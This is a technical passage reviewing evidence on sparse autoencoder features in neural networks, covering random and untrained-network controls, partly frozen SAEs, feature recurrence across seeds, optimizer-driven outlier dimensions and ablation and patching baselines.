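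*Beyond SAEs* reports that for one SAE design on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, matched latents from different seeds had an average decoder cosine of 0.69, but the correlation between their activations was only 0.28. The latents were paired by decoder direction, not by activation similarity, so the correlation expected by chance is close to zero. The 0.28 is therefore real agreement, but much weaker than 0.69 suggests. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between model seeds, where at least 98% of decoder directions matched but predictions about function failed to transfer.

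### SAEs on untrained networks

Unlike a random dictionary, the activations of an untrained network contain traces of both the text and the network's architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model. Their paper is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

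| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting weights |
| Fully randomized | noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | the same kind of noise |
| Randomized except embeddings | the same kind of noise | trained |
| Control | trained | new noise each time a token appears |

Heap and colleagues scored each latent by having a language model describe it from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated it. On Pythia 6.9B, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomized models were also closer to each other in reconstruction than either was to the control. Heap and colleagues got similar results in the models where they trained the SAEs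 on ten times as many tokens.

The overlap depends on model size. Randomized versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

Most latents on randomized models fired on only one token or a few. One, for example, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. Only trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores don't reveal anything more that SAEs learn from trained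 networks, not that SAEs learn nothing more from them.

Random weights can preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. If an input x is a sparse combination z of the directions in D, then multiplying it by any matrix W leaves the combination intact:

```
x = D z     →     W x = (W D) z
```

The output has the same sparse code, with directions WD in place of D. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, and SAEs could represent the two outputs almost equally sparsely.

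Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized one, using the same settings, and compared recurrence over a range of cosine thresholds. A large group of latents stayed stable over much of the range on the trained model, but the stable share collapsed on the untrained model, where most latents were unstable. Automated interpretability scores on the untrained model could still be high. If preserved structure were the whole explanation, one might expect the untrained model's latents to recur too, because D and W stay fixed when the SAE seed changes.

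This is good evidence for taking recurrence seriously, because if the architecture, the text and the SAE recipe were enough to make features recur, features should have recurred on the untrained model too. High interpretability scores alone don't show that a network has learned anything, but they are still informative within a trained network, where perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

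It is less clear why the token features of an untrained network fail to recur. As with the spelling latents of the trained model, different runs may have divided GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens differently among their latents. The SAEs also had to use 64 latents per token. If an untrained network's activations reflect little more than the current token, its position and a rough mixture of earlier tokens, 64 latents may be far more than are needed to reconstruct them, and many different codes would do so equally well. Song and colleagues found that a k above the planted sparsity lowers agreement between seeds. Repeating the control with smaller values of k would test this explanation. If the stable share on the untrained model then rose sharply, the contrast between the two models would be weaker evidence about learning.

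### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE rather than the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random initial directions while the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder stays random while the decoder learns, so each latent responds to a random projection of the input. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder can learn, but each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

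Two of their tests need some explanation. Probing takes the latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and uses it to classify new texts. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces the values of some latents on a word like "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language, and the score is the average of success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active on average:

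| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares the baselines with trained SAEs on three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test.

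The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction at the limit of what the rule allows has the form

```
w = 0.8 r + 0.6 u
```

where r is the random start and u can be any unit vector perpendicular to it. The latent can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned. By chance, the best of this SAE's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that has learned a large part of it. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Probing fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, and causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

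The stricter baselines do worse on the tests that depend on their random parts. Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn real concepts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the average score for trained SAEs was 0.90. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.554, which is not much better than making no change at all. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the intended one. On layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAEs and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can learn little about any of them from that comparison.

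With three seeds per version, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds give these tests little power, so the other comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good. Some near-ties may also reflect weak benchmarks. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of the probing and editing procedures. Two of SAEBench's other metrics failed several checks, and the rest were noisy and not very good at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones.

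The abstract of the November 2026 version of the frozen-baseline paper concludes that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The evidence supports the milder conclusion in the paper's closing discussion, which calls the results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The abstract of the conference version by Korznikov and colleagues also says only that current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

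Requiring decoder directions to recur across seeds would reject the baselines that score well on these tests. Two frozen decoders with different seeds can agree only by chance. Two soft-frozen latents that had both moved as far as possible toward the same feature would have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7. But the encoders are free to learn, so latents from different seeds could still fire on the same inputs. Comparing their activations would show whether they do.

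### What each control excludes

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | lucky matches among many candidates | anything that SAE training produces |
| Untrained network | the architecture, the text and the SAE recipe as sufficient causes | artifacts that need a trained network's activations |
| Partly frozen SAE | a good benchmark score that needs only half the SAE to learn | errors that fully trained SAEs share |

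The gap in the second row matters most for recurrence. An SAE can absorb a feature for French articles into one for French text only if the network represents both. An untrained network presumably has no direction for French, so its SAEs have nothing to merge. On the trained network, the merged latent could recur under every seed, and it would look like a sign of learning in the comparison. The same applies to the mixtures of correlated features that SAEs learn when L0 is too low. Recurrence can therefore be much higher in trained networks than in untrained ones even if many of the recurring latents are wrong.

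Closer controls would keep more of what training produces. One control could use Heap and colleagues' version of the network with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else. Measuring recurrence on it would show how much the embeddings alone can produce. Another could use a network trained on text with the words in random order. This network would learn which words are common and which occur in the same documents, but not grammar, so a latent that recurred equally well in it would be poor evidence that the original network had learned anything about sentence structure.

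## Features shared by separately trained networks

A feature that depends on accidents in one network's training should not reappear when the network itself is retrained from a new seed. Many features do reappear, but the two networks usually share their training text, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer, and any of these can produce the same feature in both. Such features are often real properties of the trained networks, so it isn't obvious that they are artifacts.

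### Two transformers from different seeds

Bricken and colleagues trained the SAEs for their two transformers with identical settings but on activations from different tokens, so a quirk in one SAE's sample of text couldn't produce a match by itself.

Each latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was matched to the latent in the other network's dictionary whose activations correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among the transformers' 512 neurons. Some of the latents that had been studied in detail matched much better, with correlations of 0.91 for Arabic script and 0.92 for both Hebrew and DNA sequences. The analyses had already excluded 168 dead and 292 ultralow-density latents, so the median doesn't show whether the ultra-rare latents recur across networks.

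The neurons are a useful comparison but not a null baseline. Each latent had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron, which raises the best correlation a little. Latents that fire on only one token also match too easily. If both SAEs have a latent for "file", the two will correlate almost perfectly, whatever else the networks compute. Such latents appeared even when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights. Comparing SAEs trained on two shuffled networks would show how much of the 0.72 correlation comes from the tokens alone. Tokens alone can't fully explain the DNA latent, because tokens such as "CAT" also occur in ordinary text, and the network has to use context to distinguish the two uses.

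Training the model from a new seed also doesn't remove errors caused by the SAE's objective. If absorption gives both SAEs a "French" latent that never fires on "le" or "la", the two latents will correlate strongly even though they share the same error.

Low correlations are ambiguous too. Bricken and colleagues point out that they can arise because the networks learned different features or because the two SAEs divided the same features differently.

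### The "pone" latents

Latents that fire on the same inputs can seem to have different effects. In a one-layer transformer, a latent's output weights approximate its effect by giving the amount it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The two Arabic latents' activations correlated at 0.91, but their output weights correlated at only 0.23.

The most striking pair of latents fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated.

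Bricken and colleagues argue that only one output token matters, the full stop that follows "pone", and it has a large weight in both networks. The weights on other tokens look like interference from other features that share the same neurons. Training may not correct these weights, because other parts of the network already make those tokens very unlikely after "pone".

A hypothetical calculation shows how one important token can disappear in such a correlation. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens, and the full stop has a weight of 3 in both networks. The other weights average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −0.05 between the networks:

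```
full stop:       3 × 3                       =    9
other tokens:    50,000 × 0.1² × (−0.05)     =  −25
variation:       9 + 50,000 × 0.1²           =  509
correlation:     (9 − 25) / 509              ≈  −0.03
```

The two latents agree about the only prediction that matters, but the correlation is slightly negative because the other 49,999 tokens outweigh it.

To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its output weight for the token that came next. This measure rates latents as more similar when they help with the same predictions. Its results closely matched similarity in activations, so Bricken and colleagues consider activation correlation a good guide to similarity in both activations and effects on predictions in their one-layer models.

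The "pone" latent is real in the sense that both networks use the pattern to predict text. But it also depends heavily on the training corpus, which is biased toward scientific writing. At least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal. Learning the latent would not help a network trained on novels predict its text, whatever its seed.

### A feature that depends on the tokenizer

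Base64 text is a case where the shared cause is preprocessing. Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent SAE had one latent for base64 strings. Their 4,096-latent SAE had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one whose purpose was at first unclear.

The digit latent from the first section gives little support to another digit because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits. For example, it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp".

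Learning this rule lowers a network's loss. Ten of base64's 64 characters are digits, so in a random string, a network that ignored the tokenizer would give the next character a 10/64, or 16%, chance of being a digit. A network that has learned the rule can divide that probability among the other 54 characters. If it does so evenly, its loss falls by log₂(64/54), or about 0.25 bits, each time it predicts the character after a lone digit.

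The letter latent has a counterpart in the second transformer with a correlation of 0.85. The digit latent should recur too, since the same rule against neighbouring digits helps both networks. This rule reflects the tokenizer rather than base64 itself, and the pattern would disappear if every digit were a separate token. The latent is still a true feature, since the network learned the rule and uses it.

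The third latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. One of its top tokens is "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. This regularity comes from how people use base64, so it should survive a change of tokenizer. Both this pattern and the digit rule would pass a test with a new model seed, so that test cannot distinguish them.

Measured agreement also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size across the two networks. Comparing a dictionary that has one base64 latent with a dictionary that has three would give lower agreement even if both networks treated base64 identically.

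### Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimizer

The clearest example of a shared cause in the network's own training is in the residual stream. In theory, no coordinate of the stream should be special. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate would leave the network's output unchanged. A typical feature should therefore be spread over many coordinates.

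Tim Dettmers, however, reported that a few coordinates in real language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why these outliers line up with the coordinate axes. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280, counting any that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value during the test.

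They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is sensitive to extreme values. For the coordinates of one activation vector, it is

```
kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²
```

Normally distributed coordinates have a kurtosis of 3. Replacing one of 1,280 such coordinates with 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74. Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in the residual stream. After they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the outliers were aligned with the axes.

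They then tested possible causes one at a time. Standard layer normalization, which rescales the activations, treats coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Limited numerical precision was another possible cause, but rotating the trained model's weights hardly affected its performance.

The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. The resulting models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But when every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. Performance evidently didn't depend on aligned outliers in the residual stream, but something in training favoured the axes along which the layers stored their weights.

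Elhage and colleagues' main remaining suspect was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Adam scales the step for each weight separately:

```
step for weight i = −η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)
```

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. On the first step, the update depends almost only on the sign of each gradient entry. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along −(1, 1). In rotated axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along −(1, 0), which is −(0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly against the gradient, moves along −(0.6, 0.8) in the original axes in both cases. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

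#### Tests with other optimizers

Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination and called it provisional. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same small model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Other researchers looked for faster optimizers that still avoid the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which randomly rotates the gradients, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tests SOAP, which also runs Adam in rotated coordinates but learns the rotation during training. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust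 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry.

| Study | Parameters | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with another optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | 12 million | over 100* | SGD with momentum: about 0* |
| Kaul and colleagues | 130 million | 140 | SGD with momentum: 5.0; OrthoAdam: 3.0 |
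| He and colleagues | 125 million | 61.4 | SOAP: 5.1 |
| Park and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1,819* | Muon: 361* |

The starred figures are excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, and He and colleagues use a variant whose minimum is 1. The rows therefore cannot be compared with one another, but kurtosis falls sharply within each row.

The optimizer isn't the only cause. Kaul and colleagues' figures in the table come from networks with three changes to the architecture. They removed the learned offsets (biases) from the feedforward layers, used a single scale for all coordinates in the normalization layers, and modified the softmax, the function that sets how much attention each earlier token receives. The standard softmax forces these amounts to sum to 1, and many attention heads put the surplus on the first token. The modified version lets a head attend to nothing. In a longer run, Kaul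 and colleagues varied the softmax and the optimizer separately:

| Optimizer and softmax | Kurtosis on the first token | Kurtosis on later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard | 515 | 142 |
| Adam, modified | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam, standard | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam, modified | 10 | 7 |

Changing the optimizer removes most of the outliers on later tokens, where changing the softmax alone has no effect. Removing the outliers on the first token requires both changes. He et al. also reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 12.0 while keeping Adam, by redesigning the network without its usual normalization layers. They attribute the extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

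Park and colleagues found that the outliers return even when Adam trains only the embeddings. With Muon training everything else, excess kurtosis was 1,575, nearly as high as with Adam throughout. They reduced it to 0.04 by also using a single normalization scale and adding matrices that spread the embeddings over all coordinates. Average benchmark scores were 41.4 without outliers and 41.5 with them, so outliers evidently aren't necessary for good performance.

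The choice of optimizer seems to matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. If pretraining creates the activation outliers, brief fine-tuning may not remove them.

#### Real, recurring and unnecessary

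Outlier dimensions would pass almost any test of recurrence. Kaul and colleagues report them in GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models, which differ in much more than their seeds. But nearly everyone trains language models with Adam or a close variant, so even someone surveying models from many laboratories could miss that the optimizer is the cause.

These shared features are also real properties of the trained weights, with practical consequences. Rounding weights to 4 bits raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Kaul and colleagues' largest ordinary model from 13.4 to about 3,578. In the version with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

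An outlier dimension exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE, so it isn't an artifact of the SAE. But its recurrence can't establish that it represents anything about language. Kaul and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because the same coordinates stand out for every input. After reviewing this evidence, *S2D* (2026) argues that the dominant directions of the weights carry meaning, while their extreme sizes come mostly from optimization.

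Simon and colleagues showed that large, nearly constant coordinates can kill SAE latents before training starts, and Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with the outlier dimensions. A latent could therefore recur in every Adam-trained network because of the optimizer.

Optimizers may also change representations in broader ways. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that activations have a higher effective rank with Muon than with Adam. The differences in robustness and transfer to new tasks held up over three seeds, though GPT-2 Medium was run only once. One network trained with Muon would be better evidence of whether a feature depends on Adam than several more seeds trained with Adam.

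### Neurons that recur in five networks

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison between model seeds in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using neurons instead of SAE latents. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others.

Their baseline is stricter than most. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons and repeated the search:

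```
excess correlation = average over the other models of
    (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)
```

The mixtures carry roughly the same information about the text as the neurons, so subtracting the mixtures' score removes similarity that would exist even if individual neurons had no special role. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 would qualify if the mixtures scored 0.25.

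In GPT-2 Medium, 1.2% of neurons were universal, compared with 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia 160M is about as small as GPT-2 Small, so size alone can't explain the difference.

The few universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some fired on plurals or negation, and others on medical text or places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. These results support the idea that recurrence helps to find interpretable parts of a network.

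But the most common type of shared neuron fired on one word or word fragment, and these neurons were mostly in the first two layers. Every seed used the same tokenizer, which determines which fragments exist. The baseline doesn't remove this shared cause, because a neuron dedicated to one token stands out from random mixtures of neurons in every model. The neurons are still real, and Gurnee and colleagues think the networks use them to extend what the token embeddings can store, but a different tokenizer would produce a different set.

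In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing the universal neurons disturbed the models' predictions far more than zeroing all the others. The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff for calling a neuron universal, though. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

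Agreement at one scale can also hide differences at another. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how tokens group together inside four language models trained from different seeds. The four maps had very similar overall layouts, each with a separate "spacing fin". But in two of the models, the fin formed partly as tokens were ejected from the main body of the map, and in the other two it didn't.

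### Networks with less in common

More convincing evidence would come from networks that share neither architecture nor data. SAEs make such comparisons easier because they don't rely on single neurons. Nandan and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare different language models and found significant alignment between their features.

The Platonic representation hypothesis makes the bolder prediction that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared representation of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tested whether sparse features make this agreement clearer. It trained TopK SAEs on each model's embeddings, then compared nearest neighbours by finding the 10 most similar items under each model for each item in a random sample of 1,000 and counting how many appeared on both lists. Unrelated models would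 share about 1% of these neighbours by chance.

The sparse features usually overlapped more than the original embeddings did, especially between models of different modalities, such as images and text. Masked autoencoders, image models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, had looked like an exception to the hypothesis because their embeddings overlapped little with those of other models. Using sparse features removed much of that gap. However, overlap fell between some multimodal image models.

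These models differ in their objectives and often in their training data, so many of the shared causes in GPT-2 comparisons can't explain the agreement. But nearest neighbours depend only on distances, which don't change when the codes are rotated, so two SAEs could in principle have identical neighbour lists without a single matching latent. The paper also tests the null hypothesis that sparse features in different models are independent, but rejecting it wouldn't require matching latents either. For example, a latent for dogs in one model and a latent for all pets in another are dependent but represent different concepts.

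## Interventions on features that recur

A pattern can appear in the activations of every network, and in every SAE trained on them, without influencing any network's output. Comparing SAE dictionaries can't show whether a feature affects the output, but researchers can test this by changing the feature inside a network and watching what happens. In two 2026 studies that used both methods, most of the features that had recurred across seeds failed the intervention test. A network may still use a feature that fails, and a latent that passes may not be a natural unit of the network's computation.

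### Ablation, patching and a matched baseline

Ablation removes a latent's contribution from the activation vector, and the later layers run on what is left. Patching replaces a latent's activation with its value on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with a whole component of a language model. A researcher stores the component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

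For a single latent with activation fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the two edits are:

```
ablation:   x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ
patching:   x′ = x + (fᵢ* − fᵢ) dᵢ     where fᵢ* is its activation on the other input
```

Both formulas edit the network's own activation x. Some experiments edit the SAE's reconstruction instead and feed that to the network. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect combines the edit with that loss.

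Almost any edit moves the output a little, so an effect needs a baseline. A matched-random baseline repeats the edit on randomly chosen latents, ideally ones that fire about as strongly. Here is a hypothetical case, with effects measured as the average absolute change in the output:

```
five random latents:   0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30     average 0.20
latent A:              0.90                             0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5
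latent B:              0.18                             0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9
```

Latent B changes the output, but no more than a typical latent does. Five random latents are too few for a significance test, because latent A would have the largest effect of the six by chance one time in six.

### Five stable concepts in a volatility forecaster

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) applies such baselines to a small network that forecasts implied volatility. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, and its implied volatility is the size of future price swings that would justify the option's current price. The data are the best buying and selling prices quoted on US exchanges over 45 trading sessions for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

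Finance has an advantage over language here, because the study could specify in advance which quantities the network might use. The usual pipeline looks for latents that correlate with these quantities, checks whether they recur across seeds, and patches them without a baseline. It reported five stable families of concepts. With matched-random patching, only one of them stood out:

| Family | Meaning | Effect of patching one latent |
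|---|---|---|
| Moneyness geometry | how far the strike is from SPY's current price | 4.49 times the baseline (p < 0.001) |
| Lagged skew | how much implied volatility recently differed between low and high strikes | at or below the baseline |
| Lagged curvature | how much it recently rose toward both extremes | at or below the baseline |
| Spot level | SPY's current price | at or below the baseline |
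| Rates | interest rates | at or below the baseline |

The SAE still contained the information. The study fitted linear regressions, called probes, to predict known quantities from the latents' activations. On held-out data, the probes explained 27% to 49% of the variance in lagged skew, lagged curvature, the spot price and the lagged at-the-money level, which is the recent implied volatility of options with a strike near the current price.

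One interaction also passed. When the study patched pairs of latents, the interaction between moneyness and lagged skew was larger than for all but about nine of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). Five families form ten pairs, and a threshold corrected for testing all ten would be 0.005, so this is weak evidence on its own. But the pair makes financial sense, because skew is a slope:

```
implied volatility ≈ level + skew × moneyness + curvature × moneyness²
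```

Changing the skew has no effect on an option with a moneyness of zero. If a network used lagged skew in this way, changing only the skew latent could have little average effect, especially if most options in the data were close to the money. The single-latent test may therefore have underrated skew and, for the same reason, curvature.

The experiment shows that four of the five recurring families had no more influence per latent than latents chosen at random, which their recurrence had given no sign of. The study goes too far in concluding that the concepts the SAE encodes and those the model uses are "distinct populations". A probe reads all the latents at once, whereas the patch changes one, so a concept spread over ten latents could do well on the probe and badly on the patch. The baseline latents also come from the same dictionary, so an effect at the baseline is typical of that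 dictionary's latents, but not necessarily zero.

The evidence also comes from one small network in one domain. Forty-five sessions are about nine weeks, and successive quotes are nearly identical, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than quotes. Interest rates usually move little in nine weeks, so patching the rates latents would change little.

### Recurring differences between identical models

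Fujisawa and Kondo ran a similar pair of tests on a language model in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on both models' activations together. Each latent has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If one vector is long and the other very short, researchers treat the latent as specific to the model with the long vector.

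The specific latents recurred across seeds in a check that did not rely on latents for particular words. But ablating them did no more damage specific to the mathematics task than ablating random latents of similar magnitude. This comparison used 100 pairs, which by a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so the test could easily have missed a smaller one.

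In their controls, they replaced the fine-tuned model with a second copy of the original, so there was no difference to find. When both copies read the same tokens, none of 12 crosscoders produced any specific latents. When the copies read different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many specific latents as in the real comparison, and these recurred across seeds about as well as those from the real comparison.

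This is a measured case of a systematic artifact. When the two sides read unrelated text, an activation on one side carries no information about the activation on the other, so the crosscoder reconstructs both better by giving each side its own latents, and it does this under every seed. The latents may well detect real patterns in the text, but the claim that they belong to one model is false. The real comparison used matched tokens, so this mechanism can't by itself explain the latents found there. Fujisawa and Kondo think those latents reflect a general drift between the two models' activations.

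The crosscoder's penalty is another shared cause. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, penalizing the sum of the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions encourages latents that are exclusive to one model, while penalizing the length of the two directions concatenated does not. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 under the sum, the same as two exclusive latents with one direction of length 1 each, but only √2 under the concatenated length.

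### Why a used feature can fail the test

If intervening on a recurring feature doesn't change the network's output, the feature may describe the input without being used, as may be true of the spot price in the volatility network. The network may also use the feature but have another component that compensates when the feature is altered.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated each latent and measured the change in the score the model gives that word. As controls, they ablated random latents with activations within a factor of two of the tested latent's. The word's score fell significantly more than in the controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE collection.

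They also read predictions directly from the edited layer and checked whether the word's rank was no worse than twice its former rank. In LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, 96–98% of latents passed this check, so ablation had little effect. In Google DeepMind's SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models, only 62–71% passed. Later layers could not have repaired the damage, because the predictions came from the edited layer itself, so the rest of the activation must still have encoded the word. Makelov and colleagues mention another kind of backup, in which later components that are normally inactive start to contribute once an earlier one is removed.

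Whether a feature passes an ablation test can depend on the output measure. Ablating the LlamaScope latents significantly lowered the word's score in 31 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but a researcher who looked only at ranks would have called most of the latents unnecessary.

The edit can also be too small. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell patched latents associated with a fine-tuned model, first one at a time and then in clusters that fire together. In layer 16, the strongest single latent had a peak effect of 0.207, against 1.449 for the strongest cluster. Some of that sevenfold gap is expected because changing many latents moves the activation further, so a fair comparison would use random groups of the same size and total activation.

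### Why an effect doesn't prove a natural unit

Pushing a network's activations in an arbitrary direction can change its output, too. Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can even produce the predicted change by a route the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues reduce the argument to three coordinates, where the output is the sum of the second and third:

```
input A:   (2, 0, 1)     output 1
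input B:   (0, 0, 0)     output 0

patch B along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with A's value:
           (1, 1, 0)     output 1
```

The patched network gives the output it would give for A. But it normally distinguishes A from B by the third coordinate, which the patch left at zero. The patch took the difference from the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote it into the second, which never varies between these inputs. Patching the first and second coordinates separately would show this, because neither patch alone would change the output.

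An SAE is unlikely to learn such a direction, because a coordinate that never varies doesn't improve reconstruction. The danger is greater for directions that researchers find by searching for large effects. But SAE latents have a related problem, which explains the observation in the first section that the most important latents in five models seldom recurred.

In those models, over 90% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs often rebuild this component from dozens of latents that mostly point elsewhere, with the unwanted parts cancelling. A two-latent version shows what ablation then does:

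```
activation:                 (10, 0)
reconstruction:             25 × (0.2, 0.98) + 25 × (0.2, −0.98) = (10, 0)
after ablating the first:   (5, −24.5)
```

Ablating a top latent adds a large component that the original activation did not have. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from full ablation. The latents ranked as most important were therefore mostly ones whose contributions cancel against those of other latents, and the set of cancelling latents changes with the seed. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run.

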